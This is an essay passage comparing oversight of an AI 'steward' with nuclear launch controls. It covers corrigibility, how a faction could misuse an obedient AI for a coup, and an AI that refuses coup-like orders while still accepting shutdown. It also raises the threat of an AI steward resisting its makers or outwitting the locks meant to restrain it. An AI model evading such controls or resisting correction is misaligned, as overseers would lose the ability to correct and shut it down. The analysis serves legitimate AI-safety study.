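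By this argument, an obedient AI steward is a danger to its own key holders. Suppose a council of five holds override authority, and any three members can change the steward's instructions. Three members could order the steward to accept corrections only from them. The other two would still have their keys, but the steward would no longer respond to them. A single member who controlled the steward's daily work might do the same more slowly, by having it monitor the others, collect damaging information about them and delay their messages. A perfectly corrigible steward would help in both cases if it took whoever gave the orders to be its rightful overseer.

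Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers write and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and give several groups access to the most capable models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If different suppliers provided the AI for a country's police, army and communications, a plotter would have to subvert all of them.

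The proposed rules would require an AI to refuse some orders, which seems to conflict with corrigibility. An AI that can judge one order to be a coup might wrongly judge a legitimate correction to be one. The conflict is smaller if the AI may refuse only new tasks or powers. A steward could decline to spy on a council member and still let the council switch it off, much as a launch officer can refuse to turn a key without seizing the launch centre. Plotters could then switch off the steward but not use it against their rivals.

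Launch crews were never a dependable safeguard, because the Air Force trained them to obey. Replacing them with software would remove a weak check on a president's order, while replacing the officers who decided whom to obey during the French and Soviet revolts would remove a much stronger one. The engineers who retrain or restrict an AI steward might provide a similar check, since they could refuse to make a bad correction. If the steward did its own engineering, no one could refuse.

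### Controls built for intelligent opponents

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that weapon designers always assumed an active opponent. They built locks to resist thieves with skill and time, and the armed forces wrote rules, such as splitting launch codes, to guard against their own officers.

The reply is convincing for every human threat to a steward. These controls were meant to stop people like a council member planning a coup, a bribed engineer or a foreign spy in the data centre. Dividing knowledge, requiring independent people to agree and keeping credentials out of reach of the people they restrain would all work as they do for nuclear weapons. Overseers could also adopt the nuclear practice of treating trusted insiders as possible opponents.

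The reply is weaker when the opponent is the AI steward itself. Nuclear controls had to stop intelligent adversaries, but the weapon was never one of them. A coded lock keeps a thief from using a bomb, and the bomb can't help the thief get past it. A lock on an AI steward would have to restrain the system it is built into, and the steward might understand the lock better than its designers did.

An air force can dismiss an officer it no longer trusts and still keep the missile, but people who stopped trusting an AI steward could not dismiss it without losing the work it did.

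Weapon designers could also judge their locks against the best attackers they knew of, such as the staff of a national laboratory, but nobody could assemble a test team as capable as a superintelligent steward. Soares and colleagues concluded that it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers and then rely on it being unable to. Nuclear forces have had to accept a similar risk with their officers, because they cannot design what those officers want.

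Engineers have some influence over what an AI will try to do, which gives overseers an advantage that generals lacked. But engineers cannot yet confirm that their training has worked, and an AI steward may keep learning after they have tested it. Unlike a warhead, it could therefore become harder to control over time. Overseers could give a steward new powers in small steps and check before each step that they can still revoke the last one.
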